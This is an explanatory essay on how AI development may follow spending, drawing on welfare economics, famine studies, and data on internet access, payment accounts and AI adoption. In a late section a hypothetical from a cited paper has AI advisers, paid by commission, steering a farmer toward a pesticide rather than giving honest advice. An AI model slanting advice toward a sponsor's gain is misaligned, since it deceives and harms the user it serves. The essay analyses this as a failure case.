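# People Without Purchasing Power When AI Behavior Follows Spending

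## What does it mean for AI to answer to spending?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build large AI models and sell access to them through subscriptions or usage fees. People use these models to answer questions, write software, teach and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on their own. How a model behaves depends on its developer's choices, such as which languages it handles well, what it refuses to do, and how it treats people other than its user. A developer that depends on revenue has good reason to choose whatever sells. People with little or no money to spend therefore have little or no influence on these choices, though many of them will be affected by the results.

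Economists use the metaphor of a "dollar vote" to describe a purchase as a vote for what gets produced, so that influence grows with spending. Textbooks of the mid-twentieth century used it to explain why factories make what customers buy. The economist William Harold Hutt had already named the wider idea "consumers' sovereignty" in the 1930s. The comparison with voting is limited because shoppers, unlike citizens with one ballot each, get as many votes as they can pay for.

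Dollar votes add up to effective demand, which is what people want and can pay for, as opposed to what they need. A nurse in a village clinic may badly need a diagnostic assistant, but if she cannot afford one, she adds nothing to effective demand. Purchasing power is the money a person can actually spend on a product, so it depends on a usable means of payment as well as income. A farmer with cash but no bank card has no purchasing power for a service that accepts only cards. Even an efficient market can leave such people out.

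### How revenue reaches the model

Spending on AI is uneven. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Nearly 2,000 customers pay the company $1 million or more a year. These large accounts belong to organizations that have their own staff and customers, so the figures don't directly measure how much influence each person has. Still, product teams probably have the strongest financial reason to respond to complaints from these accounts.

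The choice of tasks is where the link to money is easiest to see. Developers steer by benchmarks, standard sets of test problems that show whether a new model has improved. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, describe how OpenAI built one. They kept the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector they picked the occupations with the largest total wages, provided that people do most of the work on a computer. That left 44 occupations which together earn $3 trillion a year. The team then priced each task by multiplying the time it takes by the median hourly wage. Looking after one's own mother carries no wage, so it could never qualify, however many people do it. (The team presents the set as a first cut and plans to widen it.)

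*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) goes further and builds money into the scoring. It combines models' results across occupations using weights based on shares of GDP, with sales and management weighted most heavily. It leaves wages out of the weights, noting that they would give high-wage occupations additional influence. *JobBench* (2026), a rival benchmark, describes GDPval and similar tests as "scoped primarily by economic values."

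There is decent evidence, though, that AI development doesn't simply follow spending. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) matched 72,342 tasks from 43 benchmarks to US occupations. Programming dominated, although computer and mathematical jobs make up only 7.6% of employment. Management, which is well paid and 88% digital, accounted for 1.4% of the examples, and legal work for 0.3%. Low-paid personal care was also poorly represented. The paper concludes that convenience explains the pattern better than economic value does, because researchers favor tasks that they can state clearly and check automatically.

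This finding is real evidence against the idea that money steers everything. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the study measures what employers pay workers across the whole economy, while a developer earns from what its own customers buy. Programmers are heavy users. Anthropic (2026) reported that computer and mathematical tasks make up nearly half of all use of its Claude models in India. Public benchmarks are also an imperfect guide to what companies train on in private.

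India is both a large market for OpenAI and Anthropic and a focus of their work on languages other than English. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) announced a test of 2,278 questions in 12 languages, which 261 Indian experts helped to write. The company said it started with India because about a billion people there do not use English as their primary language, the country has 22 official languages, and it is ChatGPT's second-largest market. An OpenAI executive quoted in Hussain (2025) put "market size" first. Anthropic has gathered better training data in ten Indian languages, and India is also the second-largest market for its chatbot. Anthropic's annualized revenue there doubled between October 2025 and February 2026.

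India offers companies both a billion speakers and growing revenue, so we can't tell from this case which one they were responding to. A language with tens of millions of speakers and hardly any subscribers would be a better test. Anthropic's work in India is also not entirely commercial. The education nonprofit Pratham is piloting a Claude-based exam-practice tool with 1,500 students in 20 schools.

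The argument about safety testing rests more on incentives than on measurement. If a model leaks a client's files, the developer may lose the account. If the same model helps a client write a misleading loan offer to someone who has never used AI, the developer loses nothing unless a court, a regulator or a newspaper steps in. *The Artificiality of Alignment*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient, made a related complaint about alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. It argued that the field's leading methods were far better suited to "building a product that people will pay for" than to preventing long-term harm. The essay added that a company selling one general-purpose model gains by restricting it as little as possible, since every restriction removes a use that somebody might have paid for. It gave no figures on how companies divide their testing budgets.

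Spending shapes features more openly. Anthropic's team in India offers enterprise clients its own specialists to help them design tools for their business. Price also affects the quality of the model people get, since buyers who cannot afford premium prices use a cheaper alternative or go without. Fried describes a bet on Anthropic as partly a bet that its models will stay good enough to justify premium prices while cheaper alternatives improve.

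### The payment-weighted target

Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, supply a formula that makes the idea exact. Suppose that N people care how one shared model behaves. Describe each answer the model could give by a list of features, such as its length or its caution. Person n's preferences then form a vector, θ_n, with one number for each feature, high if the person likes it and negative if she dislikes it. Multiply each feature of an answer by the matching number, add up the results, and the total is what the answer is worth to her. One model cannot follow N different vectors, so the developer has to combine them:

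θ_shared = w_1θ_1 + w_2θ_2 + … + w_Nθ_N

Each w_n is a welfare weight, the number that multiplies one person's interests in a sum of many people's interests. The weights are nonnegative and sum to one. The team proves that the model that maximizes weighted welfare makes every choice as a single person with the preferences θ_shared would. The proof assumes that features add up in this simple way, an assumption the team lists among its limitations.

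A payment-weighted target is a standard for AI behavior that counts each person's preferences in proportion to what they pay. Write s_n for the money that person n spends, or that someone else spends on her, and the weights become:

w_n = s_n / (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_N)

If s_n is zero, w_n is zero, and θ_n drops out of the sum whatever it contains. (Free plans complicate the accounting, since advertisers may pay to reach people who pay nothing themselves.)

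A model can come to follow something like these weights even if no engineer sets them explicitly. The standard way to shape a model's behavior is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which hired labelers compare pairs of answers and the developer trains the model on their pooled choices. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that when the training questions resemble the ones users later ask, the finished model has, on average, the same effect as picking a labeler at random for each question and copying that person's choice. A labeler's weight is therefore her share of the labels, and anyone outside the pool has a weight of zero. A company that recruits labelers, chooses their questions and writes their instructions with its customers in mind could come close to a payment-weighted target without adopting one.

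In a hypothetical case, one model affects 100 people, and its developer can build either design A, which has more features for customers, or design B, which works on basic phones and includes safeguards for people who are not buyers.

| Who | Number | Monthly spending each | Total | Weight of each person | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy spenders | 10 | $20 | $200 | 8.3% | A |
| Light spenders | 40 | $1 | $40 | 0.4% | B |
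| Poor adults | 10 | $0 | $0 | 0 | B |
| Children | 20 | $0 | $0 | 0 | B |
| People not yet born | 20 | $0 | $0 | 0 | B |

Ten people prefer A and spend $200 in total, while ninety prefer B and spend $40. In the formula, each person's vector becomes a single number, +1 if they prefer A and −1 if they prefer B. With payment weights, the sum is (200 − 40) / 240, or about +0.67, so the developer builds A. With equal weights, it is (10 − 90) / 100, or −0.8, so the developer builds B.

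If each light spender cared more than five times as much about B as each heavy spender cares about A, the payment-weighted sum would turn negative and favor B. The other fifty people spend nothing, so their preferences are multiplied by zero and can't change the sum, however strong they are. If one of them is a child, a safeguard that protects the child from serious harm adds nothing to the total, and neither does the child's opinion of the color scheme.

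### Standing, measurement and aggregation

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes three decisions facing anyone who wants an AI system to follow the views of many people: whose interests or views count (standing), how to find out what each individual wants (measurement), and how to combine those wants into one set (aggregation).

Baum's running example is the self-driving car. A car can go fast, which suits its occupants, or save energy, which suits nearly everyone else. One study he cites found that energy efficiency per mile varied by 13% depending on how engineers programmed the car. A car that learns its habits from its occupants gives standing only to them. Even one occupant's values can be hard to measure. If an environmentalist drives fast, a car that copies her driving will speed, while a car that follows her answers to a questionnaire will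 save energy, and either method could arguably reflect her true view. To illustrate the problem of aggregating many people's values, Baum mentions Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from everyone who talked to it. A persistent minority taught it obscenities because each interaction counted and they interacted the most.

A developer that builds whatever sells makes all three decisions by one rule, which is to count payments. Only people who pay have standing. A person's purchases measure what she wants, so a wish for something nobody offers, or for something she cannot afford, is not recorded. Preferences are aggregated by adding up dollars. Better information therefore does little for the fifty people with zero weight. Even if a developer interviewed all twenty children and learned exactly what they want, their answers would add nothing under the payment rule.

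Baum also argues that designers cannot avoid these decisions by leaving them to a process, since somebody must first decide how the process works. The same applies to companies that say they simply give people what they want, a policy that sounds neutral but includes a decision about whose wants matter. Whether that decision is fair is a separate moral question.

### What else moves a developer

No developer follows spending alone. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, a legal form for companies that pledge to balance shareholders' interests against the public good. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock offering, states that the company must balance the financial interests of its stockholders, the interests of "those materially affected by our conduct," and the long-term benefit of humanity. A person can be materially affected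 without buying anything, so on paper the duty extends well beyond customers. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic can also elect a majority of the company's board.

It is uncertain how firmly this arrangement binds the company. Experts interviewed for *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) thought it left the company wide leeway to decide whether it is benefiting society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, expected the real test to come when the public benefit gets expensive. *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (Axios, 2026) suggested that some investors might discount the stock because of this potential cost.

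Reputation is harder to separate from revenue. The Gradient's essay pointed out that Anthropic's marketing relied heavily on its promise of a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. If a reputation for safety attracts customers, some conduct that looks principled is also a response to customer spending, and it may last only as long as customers care about safety.

The formula can include commitments that counteract the influence of spending. Wojtowicz and colleagues consider a developer who sets a floor, a minimum level of welfare that the model must leave everyone with. This has the same effect as giving extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below the floor. Their weight rises from w_n to w_n + η_n, where η_n is just large enough to keep them at the floor. Someone who spends nothing can then have a positive weight. When the team tried this on the preferences of 2,387 people over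 chatbot answers, nobody fell below the chosen floor, and average welfare dropped further as the floor rose. A law or a company's stated principles could work in the same way if someone enforces them.

### A gap or a defect?

Suppose everyone had some money, a connected device and a working means of payment, while developers went on following spending exactly as before. An absence that would end under those conditions is a correctable gap, which higher incomes, cheaper phones and better payment systems would close. An absence or underweighting that the payment rule would still produce is a basic defect. Fixing it would require a different rule, or some other influence strong enough to offset the payment rule.

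The ten poor adults in the example look like a gap, because B would overtake A under the same payment rule if each of them could spend a little over $16 a month, and did. The people not yet born look like a defect, because no program can give them money today. Children fall somewhere in between. A child can have an account, but an adult usually controls it, so much depends on how well that adult serves as a proxy, someone who spends or decides on another's behalf.

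The forty light spenders already have money, access and a way to pay, yet each counts for a twentieth of what a heavy spender does. The developer's accounts show that each spends $1, but not why. If AI matters little to them, the low weight accurately reflects what they want. If $1 is all they can spare, it reflects their incomes, and it would persist in any world where everyone had some money but some people had much more than others.

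## Can a market work perfectly and still ignore people?

A market can neglect people who cannot pay without being a "market failure" in the economist's sense. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no change could make one person better off without making someone else worse off, and a market fails when it does not reach such an outcome. Suppose one person owns ten loaves and wants them all, while another owns none. This is Pareto efficient, because feeding the second person would take a loaf from the first. Likewise, in the earlier example of 100 people, design A can be efficient even though ninety of them prefer B, since the other ten would lose from the change.

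Competitive markets always reach Pareto efficient outcomes if everyone takes prices as given, every good has a market, and people care only about their own consumption. *Competitive Market Mechanisms as Social Choice Procedures* (Hammond, 2004) treats such a market as a social choice rule, a procedure that, like a voting system, turns many people's preferences into one outcome. Hammond remarks that economists have rarely looked at markets this way. This view lets us ask how much weight a market gives each person's preferences.

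### The weights inside a market

In a competitive equilibrium, prices balance supply and demand. The economist Takashi Negishi showed that this outcome maximizes a weighted sum of everyone's utilities, where utility is a number for how well off a person is. Each person's welfare weight is the inverse of her marginal utility of income, the extra utility that one more dollar would bring her.

Two people are enough to show why. Person i faces a price p_g for each good g and buys a quantity x_ig of it. She adjusts her purchases until the last dollar she spends on any good brings her the same extra utility, λ_i. For every good she buys, then:

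∂u_i/∂x_ig = λ_i p_g

Now imagine a planner who hands out the same goods and wants to maximize α_1u_1 + α_2u_2. The planner shifts each good between the two people until one more unit would add equally to the total whoever received it:

α_1 ∂u_1/∂x_1g = α_2 ∂u_2/∂x_2g

Substituting the first equation into the second gives α_1λ_1p_g = α_2λ_2p_g. If each α_i equals 1/λ_i, both sides equal p_g for every good, so the market's allocation meets the planner's condition. As long as each extra unit of consumption adds less utility than the one before, meeting that condition is enough to make the allocation the planner's best. The planner is hypothetical, and nobody chose these weights, which follow from what people had to spend.

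Suppose that utility is the logarithm of income, a common choice. One more dollar then adds 1/m_i to the utility of someone with income m_i. Her weight is the inverse of that, m_i, and dividing it by the sum of all the weights gives her share of total income. For two people with incomes of $40,000 and $1,000, the weights are 97.6% and 2.4%. A dollar brings the poorer person forty times as much utility, but her weight is one-fortieth as large, so a dollar counts the same whoever holds it. As the poorer person's income falls towards zero, her weight does too.

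The ratio of 40 to 1 depends on the assumption that utility is logarithmic in income. If marginal utility fell with the square of income, the ratio would be 1,600 to 1, and if an extra dollar were worth the same to everyone, the weights would be equal. Economists have no standard value for how fast marginal utility falls, as Stanton (2010) notes in *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models*.

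In the logarithmic case, Negishi's weights would match those of the payment-weighted target if everyone spent the same fraction of their income on AI. But Negishi's proof covers goods like bread, which each person consumes separately. Many people share one AI model, and its behavior also affects people who never bought it, so markets for AI can be inefficient as well as unequal.

### Climate models that borrow the weights

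Climate economists have deliberately used Negishi's weights in integrated assessment models, which combine models of the economy and the climate. Economists use them to estimate how far the world should cut emissions. Some, such as RICE and MERGE, divide the world into regions and add up the regions' welfare. Without Negishi's weights, if such a model can move money between regions, the optimal policy includes enormous transfers from rich regions to poor ones, because a dollar does more good in a poor region.

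Stanton describes how modelers prevent this. They first run the model without trade or transfers between regions. For each period, they then calculate the weights that make an extra dollar count equally everywhere, and run the model again with those weights fixed. The welfare of people in rich regions then counts for more, so the results no longer include the recommended transfers.

The modelers openly explained why they used the weights. Keller and colleagues, whom Stanton quotes, granted that large flows of capital to poor regions would greatly improve welfare, but thought that without the weights, climate change would be "drowned by the vastly larger problem of underdevelopment." Another modeler, Alan Manne, described the weights as each region's "dollar voting rights." The modelers had a practical point, because a model whose main recommendation is to equalize the world's incomes is little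 help to a negotiator who wants to know how much to cut emissions.

Stanton's main objection is that the models are inconsistent. They count a future dollar for less than a present one because they assume future generations will be richer, but they don't apply the same reasoning to rich and poor regions today. She also thinks most people who use the results don't know the weights are there. The recommended policy is "optimal" only if redistribution between regions is impossible, and foreign aid already redistributes some income. One of her suggestions is to publish results both with and without the weights.

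A comment on her article, Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, makes the stronger objection that even if no money can move between countries, a government can still judge the remaining policies by counting each person's utility equally. This seems right only if we distinguish a ban on transfers, which removes some options, from Negishi weights, which change the ranking of the options that are left. With the weights, a sea wall that saves $1 million in a rich region ranks above one that saves $900,000 in a poor region, although neither wall transfers any money. *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (2025) compares carbon prices in RICE under Negishi weights and alternatives, and notes that little research has examined the choice between them.

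Negishi's proof describes what a market does. The climate modelers turned that description into a goal, and an AI developer does the same if it uses revenue to measure how well its model serves people.

### An economy in which people starve efficiently

A small weight still leaves a person some influence. *Walrasian Equilibrium without Survival* (Coles and Hammond, 1993) examines the extreme case, in which people have too little to trade to stay alive. Standard theory excludes this case by assuming that everyone could survive without trading, which Coles and Hammond call the "survival assumption." Since nobody has to accept a trade that makes them worse off, everyone then survives with trade as well. But Coles and Hammond point out that hardly anyone in any real economy could live on only what they produce themselves.

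Their main example is a farming economy, described here with illustrative numbers. Of 100 people, 40 own five acres each and 60 own nothing. An acre yields one sack of grain and takes one unit of work to farm. Everyone can do four units of work, and everyone needs one sack to live. The 200 acres yield 200 sacks, twice what the population needs.

The 100 people offer 400 units of work, but the land can use only 200. While everyone is alive, competition for jobs pushes the wage to zero, and people without land cannot buy food. The market balances only once the supply of work has fallen to 200 units, the work of 50 people. The wage is then a quarter of a sack per unit, so a full load of work buys exactly one sack. The 40 landowners and ten of the landless survive, and the other 50 people starve.

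In this economy, the survivors farm every acre and eat every sack of grain, and more workers would not grow more. Keeping one more person alive would require taking a sack from a landowner, so the outcome is Pareto efficient.

Coles and Hammond prove that this result holds more generally. They treat survival as an extra good with a price of zero, and show that an equilibrium still exists if the population is very large and people's needs vary enough. (In the example, all 60 landless people are in the same position, so a slightly weaker kind of equilibrium applies, and which ten survive is arbitrary.) Every such equilibrium is Pareto efficient. Conversely, under some further conditions, a market can reach any efficient allocation after suitable transfers, whether or not everyone survives.

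They also show that the starving have no bargaining power. In economic theory, a group can "block" an outcome if its members could all do better by leaving and trading only among themselves. The 50 people who starve have plenty of labor but no land, so they would gain nothing by leaving.

Coles and Hammond conclude that starvation in their model "is not a result of market failure." Competition in the model is already perfect, so people don't starve for lack of it. If monopolies or bad regulations had caused the starvation by making the market inefficient, freer competition might save people. It is reasonable to call any market in which people starve a failure, but that use of the word obscures this practical difference.

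The remedies they consider differ sharply in their effects. In the example, they would work out like this:

| Policy | Sacks for each landowner | Sacks for each landless person | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.75 | 1 for ten people, 0 for fifty | 50 |
| Food subsidy paid for by taxes on rent or wages | 4.75 | 1 for ten people, 0 for fifty | 50 |
| 50% tax on rent, shared equally among everyone | 3.5 | 1 | 100 |
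| Equal division of the land | 2 | 2 | 100 |

The food subsidy fails because it raises the price producers receive without lowering the price buyers pay. Producers pay the extra money out in rent and wages, and the tax takes it back. This result depends on land and labor combining in fixed proportions. Private charity could help, but Coles and Hammond doubt it would be enough, since each donor can leave the giving to others.

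The model is static, as they acknowledge, while real famines unfold over months of falling incomes and rising prices. Going without a chatbot also doesn't cause starvation. But the model's logic still applies to AI. Making a market more competitive does not give influence to someone who offers nothing that others will pay for.

### Famine in a good year

Coles and Hammond built on the economist Amartya Sen's studies of actual famines. In *Poverty and Famines*, Sen (1981) argued that people starve when they lose their entitlement to food, even if their country has enough food. A person's entitlement is the range of goods she can legally obtain with what she has, by trading, producing, working, inheriting or claiming state benefits. This is broader than purchasing power. A peasant who eats her own rice needs no money for it, but a laborer paid in cash depends on both his job and the price of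 rice.

Bangladesh in 1974 is one of his cases. Severe floods began in late June, and the average retail price of coarse rice rose by 78% between July and October. At one stage, nearly 6,000 relief kitchens fed 4.35 million people, more than 6% of the population. The official death toll was 26,000, but one estimate put deaths at 80,000 to 100,000 in Rangpur district alone. Yet rice output per head that year was 0.139 tons, the highest of any year from 1971 to 1975.

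Food supply depends on imports as well as output, and the government was short of food to distribute. Grain imports fell from 2.34 million tons in 1973 to 1.69 million in 1974. In September and October they were less than a fifth of their level a year earlier, while the United States was threatening to cut off food aid over Bangladesh's jute exports to Cuba. Sen accepts that low stocks limited the relief effort, but denies that this explains why so many people needed relief. Hossain (1999), in *Professor Amartya Sen and the 1974 Bangladesh Famine*, agrees that a sudden fall in the food supply was not the cause. He blames government policies that set off inflation in 1972 and had impoverished many rural people before the floods came. Other scholars have questioned the quality of the food statistics, so the case is open to dispute.

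Famine can occur even during an economic boom. *Food, Economics and Entitlements* (Sen, 1985) describes how war spending raised incomes in Calcutta and other towns in 1943, while much of rural Bengal's laboring population gained nothing. City dwellers could then pay more for food, which was enough to price out rural laborers even if their own cash incomes did not fall. Two to three million people died, according to Osmani's *The Entitlement Approach to Famine*. Something milder could happen with AI if businesses bid up the price of computing power that cheap or free services also need.

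These famines show that the total supply of a good can be a poor guide to who gets it. They do not show that an efficient market starved anyone, because wartime Bengal and flooded Bangladesh were far from textbook markets. Sen uses "entitlement" to describe what the law allows, not what people deserve, and he wrote that famine deaths can reflect "legality with a vengeance."

### When competition does serve the user

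So far the market has served people according to what they bring to it. A recent result about AI is more hopeful. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026; first appeared in 2025) shows that a user can do well even if every available model has the wrong goals, as long as those goals are wrong in different ways.

One of the paper's examples is a doctor who consults several AI models about treatments. Each model favors good treatments but also leans towards its own sponsor's drugs, so no single model's goals match the doctor's. But if every drug company sponsors a model, the biases cancel out, and the average of the models' goals is what the doctor wants.

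The general condition uses a convex hull, which is the set of all weighted averages of some points. If each provider's goals were a pin on a board, the convex hull would be the area inside a rubber band stretched around the pins. Let u_A(a, y) be the user's utility, between 0 and 1, when she takes action a and the state of the world is y. Let U_i(a, y) be provider i's utility. The condition requires nonnegative weights w_i that sum to one, and a constant c, such that for every a and y:

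| w_1U_1(a, y) + … + w_kU_k(a, y) + c − u_A(a, y) | ≤ ε

The number ε measures how far the user's goals lie from the nearest point in the hull. In one version of the model, the user tests every provider's AI and then uses only the one that serves her best. Collina and colleagues prove that in any equilibrium, meaning that no provider could gain by changing only its own AI, she does at most 2ε worse than she would with a perfectly aligned AI.

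The proof works by contradiction. Suppose she ended up more than 2ε worse off than with an aligned model. Any provider could then win her over by offering the model that is best for her. In equilibrium no provider wants to, so each must like the current outcome at least as much as the one she would prefer. The weighted average of their utilities must then be at least as high under the current outcome. But that average is within ε of her own utility, so she can be at most 2ε worse off, which contradicts the assumption.

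Their experiments suggest that mixtures can come closer to a person's views than any single model. They had a language model rate 1,000 ethical scenarios under each of 100 variants of one prompt. The best weighted average had about 52% less error than the best single variant. For film ratings by real people, the reduction was about 71%. Mixtures of nine language models also matched individual answers to American opinion surveys better than the best single model. But these results measure average error, and the theorem depends on the worst error across all actions and states. A survey of Americans also can't show whether the hull reaches people whom AI companies have never had a reason to serve.

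The condition can fail. Suppose a farmer can buy a pesticide, worth 0.6 to her, or use a free remedy, worth 1 in seasons when it works and 0 when it doesn't. The remedy works half the time, and the AI models can predict when, but she can't. Honest advice would give her an average of 0.8. But suppose every provider earns a commission on the pesticide and nothing on the remedy, so each has a utility of 1 if she buys the pesticide and 0 if she doesn't.

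All the providers now have the same goal, so the hull shrinks to a single point and ε is 0.7. The theorem guarantees her at least 0.8 minus 1.4, or −0.6, which is an empty guarantee because the scale starts at 0. Without useful advice she buys the pesticide every season and gets 0.6. A provider that told her the truth would lose the commission in half of all seasons. One provider that shared her goals would be enough to restore the full guarantee, but twenty more of the same kind would change nothing.

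If the farmer could pay for a subscription, some provider might have a reason to tell her the truth. Her lack of money also matters because the theorem assumes that she can try all the models. The theorem covers only one user, or many users with identical goals. A patient benefits from the doctor's choice of model only to the extent that the doctor cares about the patient. Collina and colleagues leave open how to test which users today's market covers.

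### What a working market promises

Inefficiency and exclusion are different problems, and AI markets can have either or both. Suppose an AI company has idle servers at night, and a school that cannot pay could use them without making anyone worse off. Leaving them idle is inefficient and also excludes the school. If the servers are instead busy with work for a bank, the school is still excluded, but the arrangement is efficient because helping the school would make the bank worse off.

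The same distinction applies to harm. Economists would normally call the damage from the misleading loan offer a market failure. One textbook solution is for the two sides to bargain, but if the law allows the practice, the borrowers must pay to stop it. Borrowers with no money can offer nothing, so no deal would leave both sides better off, and the harmful outcome counts as efficient. People not yet born cannot bargain at all, so their case is a missing market.

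In a working market, people who have money, property or skills that others want are at least as well off trading as not trading, and no opportunity for mutual gain goes unused. They may still be worse off than they were the year before, as rural laborers in Bengal were. People with nothing to trade are guaranteed only that no improvement for them will be left out if it would make no one else worse off. A safeguard that protects them but makes the model slightly slower for paying customers falls outside that guarantee.

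## Who pays nothing for AI, and do they still influence it?

Billions of people lack the internet connection, means of payment or spare money needed to buy an AI subscription. But most people who use AI don't pay for it either, and companies serve them anyway. If free users shape AI as much as paying users do, payment matters far less than the argument so far suggests.

### Offline, without an account, or poor

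The ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 2 billion people are offline, about a quarter of humanity. In high-income countries 93% of people use the internet, compared with 32% in low-income countries. Lack of coverage is no longer the main cause, since networks of at least 3G standard reach 97% of the world's population and more than 1.5 billion of the people offline live within range of one. Many of them can't afford to connect. In the least developed countries, the median price of a mobile data plan is 6.1% of average income, about three times a common international target for affordability. People who earn less than the average would have to spend a larger share of their income on the same plan. Only 57% of people aged ten and over in low-income countries own a mobile phone.

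Someone who is online may still have no way to pay. According to the World Bank's *The Global Findex Database 2025* (2025), which draws on interviews with nearly 150,000 adults, 1.3 billion adults have no account with a bank, a mobile-money service or anything similar. Nearly 900 million of them have a phone and 530 million have a smartphone, so many could use a free chatbot but couldn't easily subscribe to one. Even people with accounts may not pay online. In low- and middle-income countries, 36% of adults shop online, but a third of those shoppers pay on delivery, so only about a quarter of adults pay for goods online.

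About one person in ten, or 824 million people, lived in extreme poverty in 2024, which the World Bank (2026) defines as living on less than $3.00 a day. The bank expects the share to fall only slightly by 2026, to 9.8%. Our World in Data puts the current rate at 43% in sub-Saharan Africa and below 2% in South Asia.

The three figures add up to about 4.1 billion people, but that total is far too high because the groups overlap. Lack of money is the main reason adults have no account, and the main reason people have no smartphone and so don't use the internet. The World Bank's *The Global Findex 2025* (2025) reports that in low- and middle-income countries, 31% of adults without an account have no phone of any kind. Worldwide, roughly 400 million adults have neither an account nor a phone. Women are more likely than men to have neither, but the World Bank found that coming from a poor household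 lowers a person's chances of having a phone or an account more than being a woman does.

The overlap is far from complete, though. In India, the most common reason people give for having no account is that a relative already has one. The counts of poor and offline people also include children, while the count of people without accounts covers only adults.

ChatGPT Plus, the standard paid plan for OpenAI's chatbot, costs $20 a month. The average person in extreme poverty consumes about $1.95 a day, according to the World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world*, or $59 a month. The subscription looks like a third of her budget, but the real share is much higher. The World Bank adjusts its figures for local prices, so her money buys at home what $59 would buy in the United States. If prices where she lives are 40% of American ones, that money would exchange for only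 about $24, and a company abroad charges her at the exchange rate. The subscription would then cost more than four-fifths of everything she consumes, including any food she grows herself and can't spend. (The World Bank uses 2021 prices, so inflation since then would lower the share somewhat.)

People well above the poverty line would struggle too. More than 80% of South Asians live on $3 to $10 a day. Someone living on $10 a day, with the same local prices, would spend about a sixth of her budget on the plan.

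### Where people use AI

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 27.5% of people aged 15 to 64 in the Global North used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 15.4% in the Global South. The Global North and South roughly correspond to richer and poorer countries.

Microsoft estimates this use from anonymous records of activity on its own products, then adjusts for each country's population, internet access, and mix of devices and operating systems. The estimates are probably less reliable in countries where most people go online by phone, since hardly any phones run a Microsoft operating system.

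Internet access accounts for a good part of the gap. By Microsoft's figures, 90.1% of people in the North have access, compared with 65.7% in the South. Dividing AI use by access gives a rate of about 31% among internet users in the North and 23% in the South, which lowers the ratio between the regions from 1.8 to 1.3. This calculation is crude, partly because Microsoft's method already uses internet access to estimate AI use. Still, other factors also seem to limit use. Fewer people in the South have digital skills, and AI works less well in many of their languages.

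It is hard to tell whether poorer countries are catching up. Microsoft reports that the gap in AI use between the Global North and South widened from 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 12.1 in early 2026. The relative gap barely changed, as people in the North were 1.75 times as likely to use AI at the start of that period and 1.79 times as likely at the end. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) says the gap is closing, with use growing faster in parts of Latin America, Africa and Oceania than elsewhere. Its published evidence is largely rankings of countries by messages per person. In an earlier set of rankings, from OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026), Haiti rose from 91st to 82nd and Tanzania from 102nd to 96th. A country can climb the rankings while the leaders pull further ahead in absolute terms, so both companies may be right.

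National income predicts use fairly well. Anthropic's January Economic Index report (2026) found that a country with 1% higher GDP per person has about 0.7% more use of Claude models per person. Use therefore varies less than income does. If one country's income per person is 40 times another's, the same ratio as in the earlier example of market weights, its predicted use per person is about 13 times as high. The report found no sign that countries were converging in use between August and November 2025.

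Strauss (2026), in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, objects that a single estimate for all countries hides differences between income groups. He divided the 114 countries in Anthropic's data into three equal groups by income and estimated the relation between income and use within each. A 1% difference in income went with a 0.76% difference in use in the poorest group, 0.63% in the richest and only 0.44% in the middle. He argues that middle-income countries such as Brazil and Thailand don't need to wait until they are richer, because education, infrastructure and English can also raise adoption.

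Income is less strongly related to Claude use in the middle group, but the relation hasn't disappeared. Poland, the richest country in that group, has about four times the income of South Africa, the poorest, and at Strauss's lower figure it would still use Claude almost twice as much per person. Strauss says that much of the world's population lives in middle-income countries, but his own middle group leaves out India and Indonesia, which he counts as low-income, and China is missing from the data. His result makes things look slightly worse for the people this subject concerns most, because income matters most among the poorest countries.

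### Why companies serve people who don't pay

Companies give AI away, so people can use it without paying. According to The Decoder's *Only 5 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users pay*, only about one in twenty ChatGPT users has a subscription, and almost 90% of users live outside the United States and Canada.

This is a serious objection. Hundreds of millions of people who pay nothing have a product that nobody could have bought at any price in 2020. Everyone else also wants much of what paying customers want. If a bank pays for a model that makes fewer arithmetic mistakes, a market trader on the free plan gets more accurate sums too. Under the payment formula, a free user does well whenever her preferences happen to resemble those of the people who pay.

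But the trader had no say. If she needs something the bank doesn't, such as an app that works on a weak signal, the bank's money won't get it for her. Whether she has any influence of her own depends on what the company gets from serving her.

Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks app use, told the news site TechCrunch in February 2026 that India accounts for about 20% of the world's downloads of generative AI apps but only 1% of the revenue. PoweredByAI's *India’s AI boom pushes firms to trade near-term revenue for users* reprints the article. This widely repeated figure covers all generative AI apps, not ChatGPT alone, and counts only purchases inside apps, so it omits business contracts. Sensor Tower's annual report, described in Rediff's *India Saw 16% Of Global GenAI App Downloads In 2025* (2026), puts India's share at 16% of downloads and less than 1% of revenue for all of 2025. By either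 estimate, a download in India brought in about a twentieth as much revenue as a download elsewhere, or less.

Free offers partly explain the low spending on AI in India. OpenAI gave Indian users free access to ChatGPT Go, its cheaper plan, and the AI search company Perplexity bundled its paid version with a phone company's service. Both offers have ended. But Indian users spend little on apps of all kinds. PoweredByAI's *India’s app market is booming* reports revenue of about $0.03 per download in India, against more than $0.20 in Southeast Asia and Latin America.

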